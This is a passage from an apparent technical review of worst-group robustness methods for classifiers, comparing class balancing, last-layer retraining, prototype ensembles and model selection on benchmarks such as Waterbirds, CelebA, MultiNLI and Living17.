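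MetaShift has also been difficult for newer methods that do have attribute labels. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, report results for two of them, PDE and ElRep. Both score at least 88% on Waterbirds and 91% on CelebA. On MetaShift they score 78.1% and 72.1%, below ERM's 82.6%.

DFR, which refits the final layer on validation data, reached 89.0% on Waterbirds. In the Waterbirds validation set, unlike the training set, each kind of bird appears equally often on each background. Balancing the classes therefore balances all four groups, even without attribute labels. Classifier retraining (CRT) also refits the final layer with balanced classes, but on the training data, and reached only 76.3%.

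The negative result for unseen attributes is partly due to the experiment's design. ImageNetBG and Living17 have classes of equal size and no attribute labels, so balancing methods have no imbalance to correct. Three reweighting methods have exactly the same scores as ERM on both datasets. The method with the 5.4-point gain on Living17 retrains the classifier with class weights, but those weights are all equal here, so the gain must come from something else, such as the additional training.

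### Features or classifier

Yang and colleagues then split each network into its feature extractor and its final classifier. They trained each part in three ways: normally, with balanced sampling, and with reweighting. They balanced groups where attribute labels existed and classes where they didn't. The table gives the average change in worst-group accuracy relative to normal training.

| Dominant mechanism | Balancing the feature learning | Balancing the classifier |
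|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The two-feature model explains most of this. In that model, a symmetric spurious correlation changes only the weight on the background, and class imbalance changes only the bias. Both are parameters of the final classifier, so refitting it on balanced data is enough to correct them. Rare or unseen backgrounds change neither parameter. If they cause errors in a real network, it is probably because the network learned poor features from too few or too similar examples, and refitting the final classifier cannot add features that the network never learned.

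There is good independent support for rebalancing groups to correct for spurious correlation. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why refitting the last layer works so well. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that refitting exploits differences between the features of familiar and new images. Refitting did not improve on ERM when the new data had the same group proportions as the training set, but a more even mixture raised worst-group accuracy sharply. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the group proportions of the data, not from refitting itself.

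The evidence that attribute imbalance acts through the features is much weaker. The gain of 1.1 points is only slightly larger than its standard error, which is about 0.9 points. This estimate is based on how much ERM varied between seeds, and it assumes the gain is averaged over MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, the two datasets with attribute imbalance alone.

MultiNLI is a better test. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* lists results for group-aware priors, a method by Rudner and colleagues that uses a small set of examples with attribute labels to favour network weights that do well on every group. Adjusting the whole network with this method, instead of only the last layer, added 3.5 points of accuracy on MultiNLI (from 74.3% to 77.8%), but only 0.6 points on Waterbirds and nothing on CelebA. So the features do seem to matter more on MultiNLI.

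But the classifier matters on MultiNLI too. The same list gives 74.7% for DFR from its original paper, about 8 points above a typical ERM score, whereas Yang and colleagues measured only 63.8%. Their average of 0.0 for balancing the classifier may therefore reflect how they trained on MultiNLI more than anything general about rare attributes. MultiNLI may contain a mild spurious correlation as well as a rare attribute, which would explain why both parts of the network need correcting.

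Rarity may also cause fewer errors than one would expect, which would leave less for a correction to fix. *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* (2025) found that the accuracy of ordinary networks was generally higher and more stable on images with common attribute values, but was not consistently low on images with rare ones.

### Correcting a correlation in the features

That refitting the classifier works against a spurious correlation does not mean that changing the features can't help. Park and colleagues derive a formula for the error on the worst group that includes both possibilities. Let $\beta$ be the weights of the classifier, $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ the average difference between the features of the same class on different backgrounds, and $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ the average difference between classes on the same background. In the usual case, where the conflicting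 groups do worst,

$$E=\Phi\left(\tfrac12\,\mathrm{cor}(\beta,\Delta_{\text{spur}})\,\lVert\Delta_{\text{spur}}\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{cor}(\beta,\Delta_{\text{core}})\,\lVert\Delta_{\text{core}}\rVert\right).$$

Here $\mathrm{cor}$ measures how closely the weights align with a direction, and the norms account for the spread of the features. A new last layer can lower the first alignment. Changing the features can shrink $\lVert\Delta_{\text{spur}}\rVert$, which leaves less information about the background for any classifier to use.

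SCER adds both terms to a worst-group loss and needs attribute labels in training. The natural comparison is GroupDRO, which uses a worst-group loss without these terms. SCER scored higher than GroupDRO on Waterbirds (91.2% against 78.6%), CelebA (91.4% against 89.0%) and MetaShift (86.7% against 85.6%). The terms also involve the classifier's weights, so the gains may not come from the features alone.

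*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) also found that separating features and rebalancing data can complement each other. One of the best methods combined rebalancing with a penalty on distance correlation, a measure of statistical dependence, to separate label features from attribute features. It beat the baseline by about 10% on handwritten digits whose correlation with writing style was reversed at test time.

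Balancing the groups during feature learning, as Yang and colleagues did, is a weaker intervention because it changes how often the network trains on each group without directly discouraging it from encoding the background.

Equal group sizes are not always the best target. Pan and colleagues show that several different mixtures of groups can be optimal, including some far from balanced, and that the most useful change to the mixture is not always towards balance. Across several datasets, their method of choosing which groups to enlarge could outperform moving towards balance, but this advantage disappears under a pure spurious correlation.

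### An ensemble of prototypes

The most direct attempt to overturn the result of 2023 is the diversified prototypical ensemble (DPE), which its developers tested on nine of the same datasets. DPE keeps the features of an ERM-trained network and replaces the final layer with 15 small classifiers. Each has one *prototype* per class, a point in feature space that stands for a typical member. An input $x$ with features $f(x)$ belongs to class $y$ with probability

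$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(-D(f(x),p_y)\right)}{\sum_k\exp\left(-D(f(x),p_k)\right)},$$

where $p_y$ is the prototype of class $y$ and $D$ is a scaled distance between the two vectors after each has been normalized to length 1.

DPE trains the classifiers one after another, each on a different random subset of the validation data with equal numbers of examples from each class. A penalty discourages a new prototype from resembling earlier prototypes of the same class. The final prediction averages the outputs of all 15 classifiers. Ideally, the prototypes of a class such as waterbirds will capture different kinds of bird, so that birds in unusual settings are close to at least some of them.

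The developers used two networks for most datasets, one trained like those of Yang and colleagues and one trained longer with more image augmentation. The table shows worst-group accuracy without attribute labels.

| Dataset | Mechanisms | ERM | DFR | DPE | ERM, stronger training | DPE, stronger training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | correlation | 82.1% | 81.4% | 84.1% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
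| CelebA | correlation, class | 57.6% | 73.7% | 81.9% | 66.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | correlation, class, attribute | 69.1% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 77.9% | 94.1% |
| CheXpert | class, attribute | 41.7% | 75.8% | – | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| CivilComments | class, attribute | 63.2% | 64.4% | 69.9% | 69.4% | 68.9% |
| MultiNLI | attribute | 66.4% | 63.8% | 69.3% | 66.5% | 70.9% |
| NICO++ | class, attribute, unseen | 35.0% | 38.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
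| ImageNetBG | unseen | 76.8% | 74.4% | 87.9% | 86.4% | 88.1% |
| Living17 | unseen | 48.0% | – | 54.0% | 53.3% | 63.0% |

DFR is a fairer comparison for DPE than ERM is, because DFR also learns from the validation data. On the ordinary networks, DPE beats DFR on every dataset where both have a score, with margins ranging from 2.0 points on Waterbirds to 13.5 points on ImageNetBG.

Results for attribute imbalance are mixed. With stronger training, DPE gains 4.4 points on MultiNLI and 1.2 on CheXpert, but loses 0.5 on CivilComments. Automatic feature reweighting, another last-layer method, gives more weight to the examples that ERM gets wrong. It does better than DPE on MultiNLI, with 73.4%.

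The CheXpert baseline is also puzzling because stronger training raised its worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.6% but lowered its average accuracy from 88.6% to 79.4%, almost exactly matching methods with class balancing. Longer training and augmentation alone are unlikely to have that effect, so the baseline may have included some form of class balancing.

The three datasets are not equally reliable evidence on unseen attributes, and the NICO++ result is weak. The object and context combinations missing from its training set still occur in its validation set, where DPE learns its prototypes, so they are no longer unseen at test time. The worst group is also so small that a few images may decide the outcome.

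On ImageNetBG, stronger training alone gained 9.6 points and DPE then added 1.7, so most of the improvement came without a special correction.

Living17 provides the best evidence of progress, with gains of 6.0 and 9.7 points. Its validation set probably contains no unseen subtypes, because the exact nine-to-one ratio of training to validation images (39,780 to 4,420) suggests a random split. The ensemble's design also seems to matter. A vote among three standard classifiers on the same features reached 47.0% on Living17, 16 points below DPE, but came within about two points of DPE on Waterbirds and within one on CelebA.

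The test subtypes in Living17 may not have been "unseen" in the DPE experiments. Living17 consists of ImageNet images, and Yang and colleagues trained their networks for it from scratch, whereas the DPE paper reports using pretrained networks for image data. If those weights came from ImageNet, the network had already learned to recognise the test subtypes. That could explain why the paper's ERM baseline is 48.0% rather than 27.7%, a larger difference than DPE's gain on this dataset.

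If the gain on Living17 is real, it also qualifies the conclusion about features and classifiers. DPE does not change the features, so they must have contained useful information about the new subtypes that an ordinary final layer did not use.

Both DPE and DFR depend on the validation data, which on Waterbirds lack the spurious correlation. A hospital may not have a validation set without the correlation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) therefore compares corrections when data are scarce, the correlation is extremely strong, and the validation set also contains it. Earlier comparisons mostly left this case out, although it is probably common in medicine.

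### Larger pretrained models

Yang and colleagues found that the data used for pretraining affected worst-group accuracy more than the type of network or the pretraining method did. The effect varies with the dataset. The table shows a vision transformer pretrained with supervision on 1.2 million images (ImageNet-1K), 14 million (ImageNet-21K) or 3.6 billion (SWAG, from Instagram), again without attribute labels.

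| Pretraining data | CheXpert, ERM | CheXpert, DFR | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DFR | NICO++, ERM | NICO++, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 40.4% | 71.5% | 49.4% | 81.2% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| ImageNet-21K | 47.5% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 88.9% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| SWAG | 52.5% | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

On Waterbirds, better pretraining does most of the work of a correction, and the advantage of DFR shrinks from 31.8 points to 5.9. A network that recognises birds more reliably has less need of the background. On CheXpert, DFR keeps an advantage of 18.8 points. Pretraining doesn't change the fact that one label is nine times as common as the other, so the classifier still needs balancing. (Instagram photographs may also teach a network little about X-rays.)

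Vision-language models can classify images from a written description of each class, without any training on the task. When they do, the group proportions in CelebA's training set don't affect them. Any bias comes from the pretraining data or the wording of the descriptions. The four mechanisms may operate there too, but an evaluator can't measure them in the usual way because nobody has counted the groups in the billions of web images used for pretraining.

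Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 vision-language models. The best reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% on CelebA, close to the 90.3% that DPE reached with attribute labels. The rank correlation between the number of parameters and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA but only 0.05 on UrbanCars, where the background and a second object can both suggest the wrong kind of car. The rank correlation between the amount of training data and worst-group accuracy was 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars.

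Some of their other claims go further than the data allow. They report that larger models do worse on UrbanCars, by 4.2 points on average in 26 matched comparisons. The changes range from −48 to +35 points, with a standard deviation of about 24, so the average is compatible with no effect. They also attribute a 25-point gap between two training datasets of similar size to careful data selection, but the models trained on the two datasets also differ in architecture. Models trained on DataComp-1B and on the unfiltered CommonPool-1B both average 62.0% on UrbanCars, although those trained on DataComp-1B score 28 points higher on CelebA.

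*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared more than a dozen corrections with carefully tuned ERM on seven image datasets. Many corrections helped on Waterbirds, but few helped reliably on the other six datasets, which show people or skin lesions. RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images, was the most dependable, though its gains were often tiny. Tan and colleagues suspect that spurious correlations are easier to fix than differences between social groups. They did not sort the datasets by cause of bias, since most have several.

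Their worst-group accuracy also misses part of the corrections' effect because it groups images by attribute only, so landbirds and waterbirds on land count as one group. On Waterbirds, DFR raised the lower of the two accuracies from 84.2% to 89.1%. Their equalized-odds score, which compares the backgrounds separately for each kind of bird, rose much more, from 66.5 to 97.8. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise wavy hair, DFR changed neither measure by more than 0.1.

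Large vision-language models show the same contrast. Without any training on the task, Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters reached 91.3% on the worse background in Waterbirds, higher than any correction Tan and colleagues tested. On wavy hair it reached only 66.0%, compared with 83.8% for tuned ERM. Newer and stronger models may well do better, but these results give no reason to assume that a model that does well on Waterbirds will be fair to every group on another task.

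Research on correcting vision-language models has mostly used the same few datasets. *PRISM* (2025) and *SegDebias* (2025) both report higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. Neither dataset can show whether such a method would help with rare or unseen attributes.

### Choosing a correction

Methods that rebalance classes or groups still follow the 2023 pattern. They work well against class imbalance and, given attribute labels or suitable validation data, against spurious correlation. Some other kinds of methods no longer follow it. Since 2023, gains on unseen attributes have come mostly from pretraining and stronger ordinary training, with DPE as a promising addition.

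| Mechanism | Correction | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Refit the last layer on data without the correlation, or penalize the attribute in the features | Balancing the classifier added 8.1 (Yang and colleagues); SCER reached 91.2% on Waterbirds (Park and colleagues) | Gains are small on MetaShift, the one dataset with a correlation alone |
| Class imbalance | Balance the classes when fitting the classifier | Balancing the classifier added 11.9; the best method gained 3.6 points on MIMICNotes, which has no other mechanism (Yang and colleagues) | The largest gains come from datasets with several mechanisms |
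| Attribute imbalance | Train the whole network with group information | Adjusting all layers instead of the last added 3.5 points on MultiNLI (Rudner and colleagues) | MultiNLI may also contain a spurious correlation |
| Unseen attribute | Use broader pretraining and more augmentation, then try DPE | Stronger training added 9.6 points on ImageNetBG, and DPE 9.7 on Living17 | Pretraining may already have included the "unseen" values |

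## How much of a gain comes from balancing the classes

Most corrections for spurious correlation also change how much weight each class gets, so a comparison with ordinary training (ERM) mixes the effect of the class weights with the effect of correcting the correlation. Adding a class-balanced model to the comparison separates the two at least roughly, and it requires no attribute labels.

### Four models instead of two

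An evaluator can train four models on the same data: ERM, ERM with balanced classes, ERM with balanced groups, and the method under test.

| Comparison | What the difference measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM against ERM | The effect of giving every label equal weight | Whether the model relies less on the attribute |
| Group-balanced ERM against class-balanced ERM | The effect of making attribute values equally common within each class | Whether the trouble was a correlation or a rare attribute |
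| The method against group-balanced ERM | What the method adds beyond the group proportions | Whether the addition concerns the attribute or, for example, only limits overfitting |

A fifth model, trained with the weights $P(y)P(a)/P(y,a)$, would help with the second row, because those weights remove the correlation but leave rare attributes rare. If the method under test uses no attribute labels in training, class-balanced ERM is the natural baseline. Group-balanced ERM then gives a rough idea of how much the missing labels would help.

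The gain from balancing the classes depends on whether it comes before or after removing the spurious correlation. In the two-feature Gaussian model, balancing the classes raises worst-group accuracy (WGA) by 24.4 points while the correlation is still present, but by 18.3 points after it is removed. Class balancing therefore accounts for 65% of the total gain when it comes first and 48% when it comes second, so an evaluator should state the order along with the percentage.

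All four models need equal tuning, with the same number of trials, the same ranges and the same rule for choosing the winner, but their final settings can differ. On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues got their best ERM result after 257 epochs (passes through the data) with a weight decay of 0.001, and their best group-reweighted result after three epochs with a weight decay of 1. Weight decay is a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero. Either model would probably have performed worse with the other's settings.

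### Results on four benchmarks

Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random settings for each method and dataset, ran each setting five times, and chose the one with the highest WGA on validation data with attribute labels. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the five runs. "Reweighted" here means each training batch draws the classes, or the groups, equally often.

| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
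|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 |
| Classes reweighted | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 |
| Groups reweighted | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 |
| GroupDRO | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 |

On CelebA, GroupDRO beats ERM by 7.2 points of worst-group accuracy. Class reweighting achieves 3.2 of them and group reweighting adds 1.4, which leaves 2.6 for GroupDRO's distinguishing feature, its emphasis on groups with a high loss. With five runs per method, the standard errors of these gains are about 1.9, 1.3 and 0.9 points, respectively, so only the last gain is clearly larger than chance variation.

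On CivilComments, GroupDRO again beats ERM, by 8.6 points, but group reweighting beats ERM by 10.7, so GroupDRO's emphasis on high losses seems to have hurt if it had any effect. Balancing the classes accounts for 6.2 of those 10.7 points. On Waterbirds, the whole sequence adds about two points, and most of the differences are within the noise.

MultiNLI's classes are already equal, so class reweighting should have little effect there. It changed worst-group accuracy by only 0.4 points, and the one large increase came from GroupDRO.

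A method can also score below the class-balanced control. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. It uses no attribute labels in training. Its average over the four datasets was 74.1%, slightly above ERM's 73.5% but below the 76.2% for class reweighting, which is simpler and has fewer settings to tune.

### Two baselines for CelebA

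Yang and colleagues found much larger gains from class-only methods. Without attribute labels, sampling the classes equally often raised WGA on CelebA from 57.6% to 74.1%. On CheXpert, GroupDRO with each class treated as a group raised WGA from 41.7% to 74.7%.

Attribute labels added nothing to that CheXpert score, since GroupDRO with the true groups reached 74.5%. On CelebA they did matter: drawing the groups equally often gave 87.4%. Class balancing therefore achieved about 55% of the gain on CelebA and all of it on CheXpert. (The scores with attribute labels are slightly flattering, because Yang and colleagues chose those models by their accuracy on the test set.)

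But the two papers report different baselines for CelebA. ERM scores 57.6% in one and 79.7% in the other, although both use a ResNet-50 with the same pretraining and the same kind of optimizer. This 22-point gap is larger than most of the gains claimed for corrections.

Better model selection explains only a small part of the gain. When Yang and colleagues chose their ERM model with group-labelled validation data, as Idrissi and colleagues had done, it scored 57.6%. Choosing by the test set gave only 62.6%. At least 17 points must therefore come from the training.

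Weight decay is the most likely cause. Idrissi and colleagues tried values from 0.0001 to 1, and all five of their best ERM settings on CelebA used 0.1. Yang and colleagues varied only the learning rate and batch size for their ResNets, and ran 16 trials to Idrissi and colleagues' 50. They also trained for about 20 epochs at the default batch size, while Idrissi and colleagues' best ERM model came after about 40. When Idrissi and colleagues chose only among models with a weight decay of 0.0001 and no early stopping, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by 9.4 points on average over the four datasets. Nobody seems to have retrained the weaker baseline with a weight decay of 0.1, which would settle the question.

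A method's apparent gain can depend mostly on the choice of baseline. The prototype ensemble DPE, using an ordinary network and no attribute labels, scored 81.9% on CelebA, which is 24.3 points above one ERM baseline but only 2.2 above the other. The second comparison slightly disadvantages DPE because the stronger baseline had attribute labels for validation, but a reader who sees only the first will badly overrate the method.

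Waterbirds has the same problem. Kumar reported a rise from 57.3% to 80.8% with inferred groups, which is still below the 85.5% that Idrissi and colleagues got from tuned ERM. Kumar acknowledges that the experiment lacks a matched comparison with published methods for inferring groups. The inferred groups reduced the alignment contrast, but we don't know how much the method would add to a well-tuned, class-balanced network.

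### The correlation that remains

Class balancing changes the proportions of the classes and leaves each class as it was. For CelebA, the training counts give the following figures.

| | Original data | Classes balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Men among blond people | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Men among everyone else | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| Odds ratio of hair colour and sex | 15 | 15 |
| Normalized mutual information | 0.11 | 0.20 |
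| Men in the whole dataset | 41.9% | 27.0% |
| Blond men in the whole dataset | 0.9% | 2.9% |

Balancing the classes nearly doubles the correlation as measured by normalized mutual information, but the association as measured by the odds ratio does not change. Balancing also makes men rarer, which creates an attribute imbalance that CelebA did not have before.

Class balancing raises worst-group accuracy (WGA) because the worst group belongs to the rare class. It gives each blond person 5.7 times the weight of a non-blond person, and this includes the blond men who make up the worst group. Hill and colleagues call this effect implicit group balancing. They conclude that it explains most of the gain from two last-layer methods that use no attribute labels, class-balanced retraining and automatic feature reweighting (AFR).

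AFR weights each held-out example by

$$\omega_i\propto\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i},$$

where $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$, and $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct label. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on the examples that the network gets wrong. If $\gamma$ is zero, only the class weights remain. The method therefore contains its own control, and an evaluator can measure what the attention to errors adds by running it once with $\gamma=0$.

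Hill and colleagues also found that retraining the last layer can recover the WGA of an optimally class-balanced network even after a first stage of training with badly balanced classes. A last-layer method that starts from unbalanced ERM can therefore gain a good deal just from balancing the classes. Moving the decision threshold can produce the same kind of gain without any training.

### Discarding, repeating and reweighting

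Classes can be balanced in several ways, and a badly chosen method makes a weak control. LaBonte and colleagues compared three: discarding examples from the larger class, sampling the smaller class more often, and weighting the loss by class. They trained a modern image network on Waterbirds and CelebA and a language network on CivilComments. To observe overfitting, they trained almost to zero loss without stopping early, using about three times the usual number of updates on CelebA.

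When LaBonte and colleagues sampled the smaller class more often or gave its loss more weight, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during training and ended no higher than without balancing. They believe that the networks overfitted to the smaller group within that class. This is plausible on CelebA, where the network has only 1,387 photographs of blond men to memorize. Over 20 epochs of equal class sampling, it sees each of them about 67 times, and each photograph of a non-blond person about 12 times.

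Idrissi and colleagues offer a related explanation from the theory of linear classifiers. Unregularized training tends towards the widest-margin boundary, which is the same whatever positive weights the examples have, so the weights lose their effect in the long run. Discarding examples has a lasting effect because it can change which ones determine the margin. Their results with networks were consistent with this explanation. Without strong regularization, group reweighting lost 12.0 points on average and GroupDRO lost 10.3, while discarding examples until the groups were equal in size lost 1.5.

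Discarding examples from the larger class can also lower WGA, depending on where the small groups are. In CelebA, the only small group is in the rare class, so discarding non-blond people keeps all 1,387 blond men and more than triples their share of the data. In Waterbirds, the common class also has a small group, the 184 landbirds on water. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 landbirds on water. This fits the results of LaBonte and colleagues, who found that discarding helped on CelebA and harmed WGA on Waterbirds.

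Idrissi and colleagues' results agree about Waterbirds, where discarding scored 82.4%, three points below ERM. On CelebA, it scored 79.9%, no better than their tuned ERM and below class reweighting. Discarding seems to have an advantage on CelebA only when the alternatives train for too long. On CivilComments, it scored 51.2%, ten points below ERM. The position of the smallest group does not explain that result, because the group is in the rare class and loses no examples.

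LaBonte and colleagues propose combining the two approaches to get some of the benefit of each. Their method discards examples from the larger class until the classes reach a chosen ratio, such as 2:1, and then samples the smaller class more often to make up the difference. At 2:1 on Waterbirds, about 111 landbirds on water remain, twice as many as after full discarding, and the network trains on each waterbird less often than it would with sampling alone.

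The mixture beat the three simpler methods on Waterbirds (81.1%, at a 2:1 ratio) and CivilComments (77.6%, at 3:1). On CelebA, plain discarding was still best, at 74.1%. The CivilComments score is 5.6 points above Idrissi and colleagues' best score with true group labels on the same four groups. The training also differed in other ways, but a class-balanced control can evidently be much stronger than the one most papers report.

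The choice of class-balancing method also affects conclusions about model size. LaBonte and colleagues found that larger pretrained networks generally had higher WGA when the method suited the dataset. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, WGA stayed level or fell as the networks grew. An evaluator who doesn't balance the classes could therefore blame model size for harm caused by class imbalance.

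### Choosing the model

Training produces many candidate models, one for each setting and stopping point, and the rule for choosing among them can matter as much as the training method. Yang and colleagues tested rules for deciding when to stop across a wide range of methods, comparing each rule with an oracle that stops at the highest WGA on the test set. On six representative datasets, stopping at the highest average accuracy lowered WGA by 15.0 points relative to the oracle, while stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy, which needs no attribute labels, lowered it by 1.8 points.

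Over all twelve datasets, the drops were 10.2 and 2.4 points. The figures show that the advantage of worst-class accuracy comes mostly from datasets with unequal classes.

| Dataset | Cost of choosing by average accuracy | Cost of choosing by worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 30.9 | 0.4 |
| MIMICNotes | 19.9 | 0.1 |
| CelebA | 18.6 | 5.0 |
| CivilComments | 13.7 | 3.2 |
| Waterbirds | 7.2 | 0.8 |
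| MultiNLI | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MetaShift | 1.9 | 1.5 |

In the six datasets whose labels have a normalized entropy below 0.8, worst-class accuracy is better by 13.7 points on average. In the other six, it is better by 1.9. Choosing a model by its worst class is thus a form of class balancing applied after training, and it should be used for every row of the comparison or for none.

Worst-class accuracy does not measure differences between groups within a class. On CelebA, class-balanced sampling scored 74.1% when Yang and colleagues chose the model by its worst-class accuracy, and 82.2% when they chose it by its accuracy on the worst validation group. Eight points of apparent improvement can therefore come from using attribute labels to choose the model, even when training doesn't use them.

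Idrissi and colleagues found an even larger effect. When they chose models by average validation accuracy instead of WGA, ERM's WGA, averaged over their four datasets, fell from 73.5% to 57.9%, and GroupDRO's fell from 80.5% to 65.6%. ERM models chosen by WGA therefore beat GroupDRO models chosen by average accuracy by about eight points.

In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tuning by validation accuracy likewise produced networks that relied heavily on the shortcut. They did badly on the small groups at test time, although they had often fitted them perfectly in training. Training accuracy on a small group is therefore not a reliable measure of how well a network will do on held-out examples from that group.

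### The cost in precision

WGA measures what share of a group's members the classifier gets right. It does not measure what share of the positive predictions are false alarms. *Precision* captures this. For the label "blond", it is the share of people the classifier calls blond who really are. Yang and colleagues report precision for the class where it is lowest, and found that across methods it tends to fall as WGA rises, which they consider a fundamental trade-off.

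Class-balanced sampling on CelebA shows how the gain arises. These models use no attribute labels in training, but Yang and colleagues selected them by their accuracy on the worst validation group.

| | ERM | Classes sampled equally |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 57.6% | 82.2% |
| Average accuracy | 95.0% | 92.2% |
| Lowest precision | 76.3% | 63.7% |
| AUC | 98.4% | 98.5% |

The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random blond person a higher score for "blond" than a random non-blond person. It hardly changed. The second network is about as good as the first at ranking faces by hair colour, but it says "blond" more readily. From the averages in the table and the size of the test set, one can work out that it finds about 150 more of the 2,660 blond people and wrongly calls about 700 more people blond. Most of the 24.6-point gain therefore looks like a change of threshold.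 (The AUC covers all the photographs together, so it could hide some change among the blond men, who are few.)

Whether this trade-off is good depends on how the model is used. If the rare label is a disease, the extra false alarms may be acceptable, or they may lead to further tests for hundreds of healthy people.

The trade-off between WGA and precision is less fundamental than Yang and colleagues suggest. In their own Waterbirds results with attribute labels, WGA and the lowest precision tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.8 across 19 methods. Last-layer retraining raised WGA from 69.1% to 91.0%, precision from 60.7% to 77.5%, and AUC from 91.0% to 97.4%. A new threshold cannot raise the AUC, so the classifier must have become better at separating the two kinds of bird. Reporting precision and AUC beside WGA is an easy way to distinguish such an improvement from a shift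 in predictions towards the rare class.

### Shortcuts that come from a rare class

The sequence of controls assumes that class imbalance and shortcuts are separate causes. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, argue that class imbalance can produce shortcuts. If the rare class has few examples, they may all happen to share an irrelevant feature.

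Suppose that a feature is present in half of all examples, whatever their label. The probability that all $n$ examples of the rare class agree on it is

$$2\cdot\left(\tfrac12\right)^n=2^{1-n}.$$

Agreement is certain with one example and has a probability of 0.2% with ten. But an image has many features, and among 1,000 independent features of this kind, about two would agree in all ten examples by chance. Examples of the common class help expose such a coincidence, because the feature will appear in about half of them.

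Reweighting does not remove a shortcut of this sort, because it only gives more weight to the same ten examples and the coincidence in them. A class-balanced control will therefore miss some of the harm from class imbalance, and the evaluator may attribute that harm to a correlation in the population when more examples of the rare class would have removed it.

The argument is sound for very small classes, but Hackstein and Bender's experiments use 100 or 200 examples of the rare class. With 100 examples, an irrelevant feature has a negligible chance of agreeing perfectly with the class label. It would typically occur in 45 to 55 of them, which is a weak association, though a network might combine many weak associations.

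One of their experiments adds a strong correlation between hospital and class to Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. One hospital supplied 90% of the images in the rare class and 10% of those in the common class. They kept the rare class at 100 images and enlarged the common one. The average accuracy over the groups was lowest when the classes were equal in size, rose with a moderate surplus of common examples, and dropped again at 30 common examples for every rare one. Extra examples of the common class can therefore improve the features, which is another reason to check before discarding them.

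The proposed remedy is to generate images that change the classifier's prediction with as small an alteration as possible, and have a teacher label them. If the teacher leaves the label unchanged, the classifier must have responded to something irrelevant, and further training on the image corrects this. For recognizing smiles in CelebA, with 100 smiling faces and 3,000 others, this method achieved an F1 score (which combines precision and the share of positives found) of 88.4%, compared with 81.3% for batch balancing.

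The comparison gives the remedy a large advantage because its teacher network was trained on better data and labelled counterfactuals for 1,000 images, ten times the size of the rare class. Doubling the number of smiling faces to 200, at the same ratio, raised the batch-balanced score to 87.3% without any counterfactuals. The improvement may come as much from the extra information as from removing shortcuts.

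The two effects are also hard to separate in research on selecting training data, because keeping only the most informative tenth of a dataset may both unbalance the classes and change the correlation. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore select equal proportions from each class, as far as the supply of rare examples allows. They then measure the correlation by a *bias level*, the largest value of $P(a\mid y)/P(a)$ over all labels and attribute values.

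Balancing the classes first is essential when using the bias level, because this measure depends on the class proportions. Balancing nearly halves the bias level of Waterbirds but raises that of CelebA from 1.6 to 1.8, although neither dataset's odds ratio changes.

Controlling for class imbalance, Dharmasiri and colleagues tested five ways of scoring examples and five ways of selecting by score on ten datasets. Two of the scores, based on a trained network's errors and its uncertainty, were much better than chance at identifying examples that contradict the shortcut on all five datasets in their main comparison. Keeping the easiest examples by such a score therefore risks removing those that contradict the shortcut. Scores based on distances between image features carried almost no information about which examples contradict the shortcut on the more realistic datasets.

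Selecting the hardest examples could lower the bias level, but it did not reliably raise WGA. Hard examples may include blurred or mislabeled birds as well as birds on the unusual background, so a selection can weaken the correlation and still give the network poor examples for learning the core feature.

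## Rare and unseen attributes: when more data helps

Balancing the classes leaves rare attributes rare, and in CelebA it made men an even smaller share of the data. If accuracy is low on a group with a rare attribute, collecting more examples of that group is worthwhile only if the classifier can't learn the same thing from other groups. An evaluator can test this by changing the group's share of the training data and checking whether accuracy on that group changes.

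### The allocation experiment

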